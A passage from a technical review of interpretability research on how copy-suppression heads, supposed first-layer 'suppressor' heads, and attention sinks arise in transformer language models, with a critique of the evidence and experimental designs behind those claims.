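The Greater-Than task tests whether a model, given "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", puts more probability on endings above 23 than on the rest. The state at the starting year hurt performance early in training and helped later in all three models, but the 410M model was already above chance at the early checkpoint, so a reversal can happen without a dip in performance. On factual recall, where a second country competes with the one in the question, accuracy fell to 8.3 per cent before recovering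 to 91.7 per cent. Subject-verb agreement showed no reversal, so the pattern is not a general feature of how these models learn.

### How the order bears on the three explanations

Of the three explanations, the result best fits the idea that negative heads suppress naive copying. In Pythia, the suppression follows soon after the copying begins to do harm, which is close to the timing McDougall and colleagues suggested looking for.

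Overconfidence seems an unlikely cause on these prompts. At the low point, the 160M model gives the repeated name a probability of only 2.4 per cent, so there is no near-certain prediction to restrain. But the head developed on ordinary text, where the model may have been overconfident about other tokens.

Tied embeddings can't explain why copying appears before suppression in Pythia, because Pythia doesn't have them. Even in a model that does, self-copying would favour "to", the last token of the prompt, rather than "Mary". The two GPT-2 runs do have tied embeddings, so tying could still affect how strong their suppressing heads become.

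All of this assumes that Pythia's suppressing head is the same kind of head as L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, which lowers the correct name on IOI. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the two can be reconciled because, in Pythia, both names already have high scores before the copy suppression heads act, and these heads lower the one that appears more often. But Dahiya and Blondin chose their heads for their effect on IOI and did not check whether the suppressing head attends to "Mary" because the model is predicting "Mary". The head might instead respond to the repetition itself, in which case it would correct the same error without being a copy suppression head in McDougall and colleagues' sense.

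### Whether the data or the circuits set the order

Dahiya and Blondin write that they can't explain why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once copying has given the model something to suppress, or copying may be useful more often in the training data, so that the model learns it sooner.

Their small training experiments show that the data can matter. They trained eight-layer transformers on Wikipedia text and replaced a fixed share of the sequences with IOI-like sentences. At 5 or 15 per cent, accuracy on new names dipped to about 46 per cent and then recovered to about 90 per cent. Without any IOI-like sentences, the models never learned the task. At 30 per cent, no dip was visible, but accuracy was already above chance at the first test after training began, so a very early dip could have been missed.

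In a simpler task, the model saw three symbols and usually had to repeat the last one. In 2 to 10 per cent of examples, the last symbol matched the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on these rarer examples, as expected if models learn the common rule first. These models learned to repeat the last symbol, but the researchers did not look for copying heads in them.

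Two models that Dahiya and Blondin trained on ordinary web text, with no added examples, also came to favour the repeated name. Neither developed a strong preference for the correct name, even after 105,000 and 200,000 steps. Effective suppression evidently does not always follow soon after harmful copying.

The transplant could help distinguish the two possibilities. If suppression depends on copying, the finished head should help little in a checkpoint from before the copying heads formed. A more decisive experiment would be to retrain Pythia without the reward for copying and check whether suppressing heads still appear. This would need a loss that neither rewards nor penalises copying, unlike Şahin and colleagues' loss, which penalises it.

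## The claim of suppressor heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Medium and Mistral 7B

The suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia sit in later layers, where they can respond to what earlier layers have predicted. *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability*, an October 2025 preprint by an independent researcher, reports heads in the first layer that also make a model less likely to give right answers. It links these heads to a mathematical argument about why language models produce falsehoods, and concludes that ordinary next-token training creates an incentive for such heads to form. Its main evidence comes from removing heads from trained models, which is weak evidence about why training produced them.

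### The effects of removing three heads

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. The researcher set the output of three first-layer heads, 0:2, 0:4 and 0:7 (layer, then head), to zero and tested the model on four sets of prompts, covering facts, negation, counterfactual statements and logic. The right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's rose by 0.40 to 0.85, depending on the set. With only two possible answers and an initial difference of 1, this would raise the right answer's probability from 0.73 to between 0.80 and 0.86.

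Removing the heads also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 per cent of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 65 per cent are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the three heads lowered the ECE from 0.122 to 0.091 and also lowered the loss on the right answers. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, the drop in ECE doesn't show whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough.

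The model's predictions also became much less spread out. The preprint reports that entropy fell by 2.4 to 3.8 nats, presumably when the heads are absent. The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of tokens the predictions are spread across, so this number fell by a factor of 11 to 45.

The researcher posted several versions in late October 2025, all with the same main figures. Version 4 of *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* covers runs on a Mac. Version 6 adds a rerun of the GPT-2 experiments on Nvidia hardware, so the GPT-2 results are unlikely to come from a numerical quirk of one machine. The code is public in the tinyLab repository. No independent replication appears to have been published.

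### The path to layer 11

Path patching is a version of activation patching that changes a single route through the network. The experimenter changes a head's output but lets only one later part of the model receive the changed version, while everything else receives the original. For example, if removing head 0:2 altered the logit difference by 0.30, and changing only what layer 11 receives from that head altered it by 0.20, that path would account for 67 per cent of the effect. The preprint reports this share for head 0:2 and interprets the path as an early "attractor" towards hedging that later layers do not fully undo.

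How much the 67 per cent figure shows depends on what the researcher patched. Everything the first layer contributes to the output must pass through the residual stream at layer 11, because later layers have no other input. Patching the residual stream there at every token would therefore capture 100 per cent of the effect of any first-layer head. Patching only the last token would usually capture less, and 67 per cent would be unremarkable. But if the researcher held layers 1 to 10 fixed, so that the head's output reached layer 11 directly, such a large share would suggest that something in layer 11 uses this head's output in particular. Repeating the measurement for the other 15 first-layer heads, and at other depths, would show whether this path is unusual.

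### Why a well-fitted model makes errors about rare facts

The preprint takes its incentive argument from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and explains them by pretraining on text and by how developers grade models afterwards.

The first part concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a model trains on N question-and-answer examples, and that a share sr of them are answered questions that occur only once. If every question has at least m possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent the model's error rate satisfies:

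error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. With 100 million examples and a share of 0.20, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. If δ is zero, the model would give wrong birthdays at least 18 per cent of the time, even if its training text contained no errors.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. It is the gap between how often the model produces these answers and how often they occur in the training distribution. If there is a gap, multiplying the probabilities of all these answers by some constant and renormalising would lower the loss, so training tends to make δ small. A small δ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE because it involves only one threshold.

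The underlying proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid when the model gives that statement a high enough probability. A model that can't separate true birthdays from false ones will misclassify some of them, and Kalai and colleagues show that its error rate when generating text must be at least about twice its error rate as a classifier.

Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right guesses, it scores 0.6 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, the same guess would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who optimise models for such tests therefore reward guessing.

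### What the theorem implies about attention heads

The theorem depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to its answers, so it implies nothing about particular heads. Two networks with the same probabilities have the same error rate and the same δ, even if one has no attention heads. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis does not rely on transformers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already described an earlier form of the bound as unrelated to the transformer architecture.

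The word "inevitability" in the preprint's title is also too strong. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A system that looked up answers from a fixed set and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text.

Pretraining rewards a model for hedging about facts it doesn't know, but this incentive gives it no reason to lower the scores of right answers it does know. If a model has no information about a birthday, spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of 5.90 nats. Putting 0.9 on one blindly chosen date and spreading the rest evenly over the others gives an average loss of 8.18 nats.

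The first layer is also an odd place for such hedging. Its heads receive only token embeddings and positions, so they might respond to an unfamiliar name but can't detect whether later layers will recall the person's birthday. First-layer heads could still supply a cue that later layers use to hedge. If so, the first-layer heads should flatten the output more for rare facts than for common ones. The researcher could test this by sorting the factual prompts by how often each fact appears in web text.

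The grading argument does not apply to GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next token. The grading itself also rewards confident guessing, the opposite of hedging. The preprint predicts that later training on human preferences (RLHF) will intensify the suppressors and reorient them. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, but those results don't show what happened to any head. Applying the same ablation to a model before and after RLHF would test the prediction.

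### Choosing three heads out of sixteen

The preprint's main statistical control compares the chosen heads with random sets of heads, and the chosen heads reportedly score above the 99th percentile. Sixteen heads form 16 × 15 × 14 / 6 = 560 sets of three. One per cent of 560 is 5.6, so five or six sets will be above the 99th percentile of any score, whether or not they have a special function. The result is informative if the researcher fixed the three heads before seeing the scores, but it is guaranteed if the researcher searched all 560 sets for the best one. The abstract mentions a prediction about an early bottleneck but does not state how the researcher chose these three heads.

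The agreement across four probes is harder to get by chance. But the probes are not independent, because any change that makes the model's outputs sharper in general could raise all four scores together. The probability that a random set exceeds the 99th percentile on all four could therefore be higher than the 1 in 100 million expected for independent probes. A better test would be to score all 560 sets on half of the prompts, pick the best set, and report its rank on the other half. GPT-2 Medium is small enough that this would take little compute.

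Heads whose removal helps on a task are common. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every head in four Llama 3 models and trained only the gates, on tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. They classed a head as interfering if its gate stayed mostly closed even under a penalty that pushed gates open. Depending on the model and task, between 14 and 59 per cent of heads interfered in at least one of ten fitting runs, but at most 1.3 per cent did so in all ten. Whether a head interferes therefore seems to depend heavily on which other heads are active. A fixed trio that always interferes would be more unusual. Researchers replicating the preprint could test whether its three heads do so by removing them alongside varying sets of other heads.

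Better calibration after removing heads isn't unusual either. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar gating method to select heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Switching off about six to eight of them lowered expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions while preserving accuracy. They looked for heads that support confident wrong answers or fail to support confident right ones, not for heads that hedge. A search for heads whose removal improves calibration can therefore succeed without finding a hedging circuit.

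### How one change could produce several of the results

The higher logit difference, lower entropy and lower ECE may all come from scaling up the logits. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3 higher than the wrong answer's on one prompt and 1 lower on another, so the average logit difference is 1. Multiplying every logit by 1.5 changes the two differences to 4.5 and −1.5 and raises the average to 1.5. This increase of 0.5 is within the range the preprint reports, but the model still gets the second prompt wrong. The scaling also lowers entropy, and if the model had been underconfident, its ECE and loss could both improve.

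Removing a head can have this effect through layer normalisation, which also accounts for some self-repair. If S is the factor by which normalisation divides the residual stream before the ablation, and S′ the factor afterwards, Rushing and Nanda show that removing a head in the last layer changes a token's logit by:

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

The first term amplifies all the existing logits whenever S′ is smaller than S. Zero-ablating one late head in Pythia-160M reduced the factor on all of the tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduced the factor on 91 per cent of those tokens. The formula is exact only when normalisation alone follows the head. Removing a first-layer head also changes what 23 further layers compute, so the result could be a rescaling, a more complicated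 disturbance or both.

To test for rescaling, a researcher could multiply the intact model's logits by a constant, chosen on separate prompts to match the entropy of the ablated model. If the logit difference and ECE improve as much as they did in the ablation, rescaling could explain the result without the heads having any specific effect on right answers. The researcher could also separate the prompts that the intact model gets right from those it gets wrong. Rescaling alone would widen the lead of whichever answer the model already favors, even a wrong one, whereas removing heads that suppress right answers should help the right answer in both groups.

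General disturbance is a larger concern in the first layer than in any other, because every later component depends on its output. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation puts a model into internal states that no input might produce, and that zero ablation changes the size of the residual stream most. According to version 1.0 of *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability*, the researcher zeroed the heads. Replacing their outputs with average outputs, or with outputs from unrelated text, would be a gentler test. The researcher also adjusted the heads' output along one direction and found that the logit difference and ECE changed smoothly, without harm to other probes. This makes a sudden breakdown less likely, but a general rescaling would also produce smooth changes.

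The direction of an ablation effect can also suggest the opposite of a component's function. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identified components that promote answering and components that promote abstaining in ten instruction-tuned models. Removing the components that promote answering flipped 31.7 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent the other way.

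### Loss on ordinary text

Removing the three heads lowered the loss on the probes, so their effect on those prompts runs counter to the training objective. An explanation based on training incentives therefore requires that the heads lower the loss on other text by enough to compensate. There is a precedent in GPT-2 Small, where L10H7 makes the right answer less likely on IOI prompts but improves predictions on web text overall. If text resembling the probes made up 1 per cent of the training data, and the heads raised the loss there by 0.5 nats, they would have to lower it by just over 0.005 nats on average across the other 99 per cent.

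One run over a sample of web text would show how removing the heads changes the loss. If the loss stayed the same or fell, that would count against the incentive explanation, at least for the finished model. A rise is necessary for the explanation but far from sufficient, because removing almost any first-layer heads might raise the loss. The rise would also have to be concentrated where the model is uncertain and the heads' hedging prevents confident mistakes, and it would have to be larger there than the rise from removing other first-layer trios.

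Even then, the evidence would concern what the heads do in the trained models. The abstract reports no tracking across checkpoints and leaves experiments on training to future work. It describes repeated runs with different seeds, but these can't be separate trainings of GPT-2 Medium, because OpenAI released only one. A researcher could use Stanford's retrainings of GPT-2 Medium to check whether equivalent heads form under other seeds, and whether their effect on ordinary text appears at the same time as the heads.

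### A different pair in Mistral 7B, and hedging in later layers

In Mistral 7B, the preprint identifies a pair of first-layer heads, 0:22 and 0:23, and an "anti-suppressor" that opposes them on logic tasks. Head numbers have no meaning across models, so the claim isn't weakened by these numbers differing from those in GPT-2 Medium. But the finding fits several explanations. The same incentive may have produced the same function in different heads. The first layers of both models may do some other necessary work, such as combining neighbouring tokens, that happens to lower scores on these probes. Or the search may just have found the pair with the largest effect. Mistral 7B has 32 heads per layer, which makes 496 possible pairs, and about five of them will always be above the 99th percentile.

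Heads 22 and 23 may also do similar things because of Mistral's architecture, whatever the training incentive. Mistral's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and these two are in the same group, although about one random pair in ten would also share a group.

Model families also differ in how much they rely on early attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early attention layers substantially disrupts factual recall in Qwen models, while GPT and Llama models depend mainly on early MLPs. The same ablation can therefore damage different computations in different models. To show that the GPT-2 and Mistral heads are the same motif, a researcher would need to describe what the GPT-2 heads attend to and write, turn that description into a score, and use it to select heads in Mistral before running any probes. The preprint's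 test on Pythia does not meet this standard because it looks for early components that reduce the variance of activations, and such components do not necessarily make correct answers less likely. Running that test on Pythia's untrained weights would show how much of the effect the architecture produces without training.

Nguyen and colleagues found hedging later in the network. For each question, they compared the logit of the best token that starts an answer with that of the best token that starts a reply such as "I don't know". Components that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining came later, often too late to change the outcome. The models were instruction-tuned, and declining to answer is not the same as flattening a distribution, so the result makes early hedging harder to accept as a general rule but does not refute the preprint.

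*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) presents a more direct rival in the GPT-2 family. It finds that the last layer of GPT-2 Small lowers the score of the answer the model is about to give, and interprets this as a way to avoid overconfidence. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the last layer likewise shifts the output away from the answer and towards an average of all tokens. During this suppression, most heads in GPT-2 Small's last layer attend to the first token, and redirecting their attention removes their part of the effect.

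## Attention sinks: training runs that change one ingredient at a time

Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last layer attend to the first token, which is an example of an attention sink. Nearly all GPT-style models develop sinks. Researchers have varied more ingredients of training runs, including the data, loss, architecture and training recipe, to study sinks than to study any other motif.

### How many heads attend to the first token

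The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the attention that the first token receives from every position in a text of T tokens:

α₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ aᵢ₁

A head counts as a sink head if its α₁ is above 0.3, and a model's score is the share of its heads that meet this threshold. The texts are 64 tokens long. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see would have an α₁ of 0.07, well below the threshold. In a ten-token text the same head would nearly meet it, so scores are comparable only between texts of the same length.

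| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% |

Sinks persist on random tokens, so they don't depend on the text making sense. They vanish in Llama and Mistral when the input is a single token repeated. These models encode only relative positions, so every copy of the token ends up with the same internal state as the first. GPT-2 keeps its sink because it adds a learned vector for each position, which still distinguishes the first token.

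In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vector (the content that a head copies from it) is much shorter than those of other tokens. Suppose it has length 0.1 and the others have length 1. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token then writes a vector no longer than 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. A head can therefore write almost nothing by attending mostly to the first token, the sink.

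Within a single pass through a trained model, the sink appears only from a certain layer onwards, and that layer can differ between prompts. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before any of them had a sink. They measured how the variation between a prompt's tokens was spread over the directions of the residual stream. This measure helped predict which prompts would develop a sink, most clearly two to three layers ahead. Editing the spread changed later sinks more than random edits of the same size did, weakening them in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthening them in GPT-OSS. "Before" in the title refers to earlier layers, not earlier training steps, so the experiment helps explain how a finished model produces a sink but not why training led to one.

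### Learning rate, weight decay and the amount of training

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The standard run lasted 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each. Sinks were absent at first, so they are not built into the architecture. They appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and involved 18.2 per cent of heads by the end.

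The training recipe had a large effect on how many heads became sink heads. Lower learning rates delayed sinks and left fewer of them, even with extra steps to compensate, while batch size made no difference. The effect of weight decay went in both directions:

| Weight decay | Sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (standard) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
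| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Sinks form without weight decay, so weight decay can't be their cause. With weight decay at 5.0 they are almost absent, but that model was also far worse at predicting text. The result at 0.5 is more informative, because the share of sink heads more than doubled while the loss got slightly worse. More sink heads therefore don't mean that sinks are helping the model more.

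*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons on Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0003 increased the share of sink heads from 18.6 to 46.0 per cent and lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 11.8 to 10.1. The paper suggests that the share of sink heads indicates how well optimisation is going, but some of its other runs fit that suggestion poorly. When the learning rate stayed at its peak instead of decaying, the share rose to 56.8 per cent but perplexity worsened to 10.7. Changing the type of MLP raised the share to 69.3 per cent and left perplexity at 10.1.

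The choice of optimiser may also affect sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that Adam, the most common optimiser family for language models, encourages extreme activations that tend to accompany sinks. But Sun and colleagues added a normalisation step that cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and left the share of sink heads at 44.7 per cent. Something that produces extreme activations therefore doesn't necessarily produce sinks.

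When Gu and colleagues trained on a much smaller sample of text, repeated for the same number of steps, sinks disappeared, apparently for some reason other than overfitting. Short runs can also mislead because sinks take time to develop. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1 billion parameters with and without a special token at the start of every text. After 20 billion tokens, 36.3 per cent of heads were sink heads with the start token and 10.3 per cent without it. After 100 billion tokens, the figures were 76.6 and 79.9 per cent. The start token made sinks form faster, but someone who stopped at 20 billion tokens could easily have concluded that it determined whether they formed.

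### Moving the sink to another token

The first token has an advantage as a sink because every later position can attend to it. It is also the only token that can't attend to any other token. Peng and colleagues argue that this makes its attention output unusually consistent, which later layers can use to recognise it. Sinks can form without explicit position encodings, since 20.4 per cent of heads were still sink heads when Gu and colleagues removed them.

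Changes to the training data can move the sink. Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of each training sequence with a random one, and the share of sink heads rose from 18.2 to 27.0 per cent. When they randomised the first two tokens, 14.1 per cent of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2.0 per cent on the first. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every sequence, that token became the sink.

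Changing what the model has to predict can also move the sink. In one run, the first five tokens were a prefix that the model could attend to but never had to predict. A sink still formed on one of these tokens, but not always the first. When each position could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, positions whose window included the start of the text used it as a sink, but later positions did not use the first token in their window instead. No sinks formed when the window was small.

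These results explain the sink's position better than its existence. Changing the data or the loss can move the sink to another token, but most of these models still developed one.

### Giving heads another way to write nothing

If sinks exist because heads need a way to add nothing to the output, a model with an easier way to do this should not develop them. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value of zero. Attention to this key counts towards the head's attention weights, which must sum to one, but adds nothing to the output. In the trained model, 73.3 per cent of heads gave this key more than 0.3 of their attention, and no head had a sink on the first token. The loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the standard model.

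In the next runs, the extra key had a fixed nonzero value. With a large value, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 25.9 per cent went back to using the first token. This is good evidence that a sink is useful because attending to it adds little to the output.

A production model shows the same pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a learned number b for each head, which enters only the bottom of the softmax:

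aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

If three tokens all score 0 and b is 3, each token receives a weight of 0.04 and the other 87 per cent of the attention goes to no token. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the model's full-attention layers leave 34 per cent of their attention unassigned in this way on average. Half of these layers still give the first token 9 to 17 per cent, but its value vector is at least as long as a typical token's, so the heads seem to read it as ordinary content.

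The most direct test of softmax is to remove the requirement that weights sum to one. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score, so three scores of −10 give three weights of about 0.00005 instead of one third each. Gu and colleagues trained models both ways, and also trained a sigmoid model whose weights they divided by their total:

| Attention | Parameters | Sink heads | Validation loss |
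|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60 million | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | 60 million | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | 60 million | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Softmax | 1 billion | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid | 1 billion | 2.5% | 3.10 |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison because the two models differ only in whether their attention weights must sum to one. To score the plain sigmoid models after training, the researchers divided the attention weights by their total, so the low figures don't just reflect smaller weights.

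Gated attention keeps softmax and lets a head shrink its output afterwards:

gated output at position i = σ(xᵢ W_g) ⊙ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the head's ordinary output, W_g is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If an entry of the head's output is 2 and its gate value is 0.05, the gated entry is 0.1. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture on the same 15 billion tokens, one with this gate and one without. They made the gated model's MLPs smaller to offset the gate's extra parameters. The gated model predicted Wikipedia text slightly better, with a perplexity of 28.0 against 29.5.

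Kim and colleagues measured the average attention on the first token, not the share of heads above a threshold. The two measures can rank models differently. If two of a model's ten heads each give the first token 0.9 of their attention and the other eight each give it 0.07, the share is 20 per cent and the average is 0.24. If all ten heads give it 0.25, the share is zero but the average is 0.25.

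In texts of 512 tokens, average attention to the first token was 0.084 without the gate and 0.013 with it. Perfectly even attention would also give 0.013, so on this measure the gated model gave the first token no extra attention. In the ungated model, the extra attention grew sharply during training in the middle and later layers. At 2.8 billion parameters, the averages were 0.147 without the gate and 0.011 with it.

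To remove most attention sinks, the gate has to respond to what the model is currently computing. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, a gate that depended on the current hidden state reduced the share of sink heads from 46.0 to 4.5 per cent. The share was still 42.2 per cent with a gate whose values were the same for every input, and 41.1 per cent with one that depended only on position. A head evidently needs to write something at some times and nothing at others, which a fixed gate can't provide.

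These results don't show that sinks are harmful. At one learning rate, Peng and colleagues found that gating cut the share of sink heads from 54.1 to 0.5 per cent and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.6. Reserving part of the residual stream for the first token also raised the average score to 54.6, but it increased the share of sink heads to 71.3 per cent.

### Changing which positions count in the loss

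The experiments above left most of the loss in place. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, kept the architecture and data fixed and changed which positions the loss covered. Their models had eight layers and about 1 million parameters. Each 96-token sequence contained four key-value pairs among filler symbols and ended with one of the keys, and the model had to give the matching value. The loss covered only this answer in one condition, and also covered the next token at every position in the other.

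| Loss covers | Average attention on first token | Three seeds | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 31.6% | 45.5%, 8.9%, 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Answer only | 4.9% | 5.1%, 4.6%, 5.0% | 33.3% |

Rizwan and colleagues compare these figures with an even split of about 1 per cent, or one part in 96. That baseline is too low because early positions can attend to only a few tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could see would give the first token 4.4 per cent on average under their formula. The models scored only on the answer therefore had almost no preference for the first token, while the others gave it about seven times an even share.

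However, the answer-only models received much less feedback during training. Over 1,500 steps of 16 sequences, they received it on 24,000 predictions, compared with about 2.3 million for the other models. Gu and colleagues had found that sinks appear only after enough effective training, so the answer-only models might have lacked sinks because they had learned less. The two groups' similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because neither had learned the task well. Choosing at random among the four values in the sequence would be right 25 per cent of the time. The additional predictions also involved a second skill, because the filler partly repeated a pattern.

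Rizwan and colleagues attribute the result to the number of positions where a head must produce an output but has nothing useful to read. As further support, they report that first-token attention was 9.5 per cent when 15 per cent of the filler was random and 43.8 per cent when half was. But each figure comes from one seed, and results from three seeds with identical settings ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent.

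The same study tested a gate and found no clear reduction in sinks. After their short training, the small models' gates were mostly open, with an average value of 0.69. In the original gating research, the average was 0.12 and first-token attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. The small models' result therefore isn't good evidence against gating, but it does show that an architecture can offer an alternative to sinks before a model has learned to use it.

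Runs on natural text largely answer the worry about too little feedback. Sun and colleagues limited the loss to a range of positions in each sequence:

| Positions in the loss | Approximate number scored | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 4,100 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 3,100 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 4,100 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,000 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
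| 2,048 to 6,144 | 4,100 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

The runs in the first and last rows include about the same number of positions per sequence in the loss and reach similar perplexity, but their shares of sink heads differ by a factor of eight. Removing later positions from the loss had little effect, and the share was still 42.1 per cent with only positions 1 to 256 included. Including the early positions seems to matter most.

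This doesn't fit Rizwan and colleagues' explanation well, because a head at position 3,000 can also have nothing useful to read. Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text by drawing attention away from distant tokens, and that short contexts make this useful. Alternatively, a head with thousands of tokens to average over may need a sink less because it can write something nearly constant by spreading its attention evenly. Measuring how much the heads write at late positions would help distinguish these explanations. The sink score should also cover late positions, because a score from the first 64 tokens alone would test these models only where the loss never applied.

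The first token's own prediction matters less. Peng and colleagues removed only that prediction from the loss and trained at three learning rates. The share of sink heads fell from 54.1 to 50.6 per cent at the lowest rate and from 68.0 to 54.9 at the middle one, but rose from 33.2 to 57.3 at the highest. The share varied more across the three unmodified models than it changed at any learning rate when the prediction was removed, which is a reason not to rely on single runs.

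### Why the objective and softmax can both be responsible

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. Gu and colleagues trace sinks at least partly to softmax. These sound like rival answers, but each experiment changed one ingredient and held the other fixed:

| Attention | Loss includes early positions | Loss covers only late positions or the answer |
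|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Many sinks | Few sinks |
| Sigmoid, not divided by the total | Few sinks | No published test among these studies |

Rizwan and colleagues used softmax in both conditions, so their experiment can show that softmax alone is not enough to produce a sink, but not whether a sink would form without it. In Gu and colleagues' sigmoid experiment, both models learned to predict text at every position, so it cannot show whether softmax alone is enough.

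The two effects are also too large to be independent. Gu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter softmax model and Sun and colleagues' standard model both had sinks in about 45 per cent of heads. Replacing softmax lowered that share by about 43 percentage points, and restricting the loss to positions 2,048 to 6,144 lowered it by about 40. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would leave 45 − 43 − 40 = −38 per cent of heads with sinks, which is impossible. The models differ in size and data, so the figures are rough, but the gap is far too large for those differences to matter. Most of each effect depends on the other ingredient being present, which statisticians call an interaction, so we can't meaningfully attribute one percentage of the sinks to softmax and another to the objective.

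Softmax and an ordinary loss aren't enough to produce attention sinks, even together, because gated models have both and develop few sinks once their gates learn to close. A fuller explanation is that next-token prediction often makes it useful for a head to write nothing, but softmax prevents the head from doing so directly. Attending to a sink token with a small value vector is the easiest substitute unless the architecture provides another, such as a gate.

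The architecture doesn't force sinks to form in every good language model. Sun and colleagues' model trained on positions 2,048 to 6,144 used ordinary softmax attention with no gate. It matched the standard model's perplexity with sinks in only 5.8 per cent of heads. Theorists have proved that a softmax model can't avoid a sink on certain tasks, but those proofs don't cover language modelling in general.

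## Attention sinks: what softmax requires and how different models build them

Softmax models can predict ordinary text well with few attention sinks, but some tasks require one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a simple artificial task. The result is a stronger architectural argument than any available for induction heads, because it shows that every softmax model that succeeds at the task must contain a sink. The proofs about induction show only that small one-layer models cannot do induction.

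### A task that forces a sink

Each sequence begins with a start token that has no content, followed by ordinary tokens and one trigger token, all with random content. Separate entries in each token's vector mark its type. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far at the trigger, including the trigger but not the start token, and zero at every other position.

Ran-Milo modelled the task on heads that other researchers had found in real models. One head in Gemma 7B becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on code but attends to the first token on ordinary prose.

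For a single layer, the theorem states that for any small ε and δ there is an error limit η with the following property. If a softmax model's largest error is at most η, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

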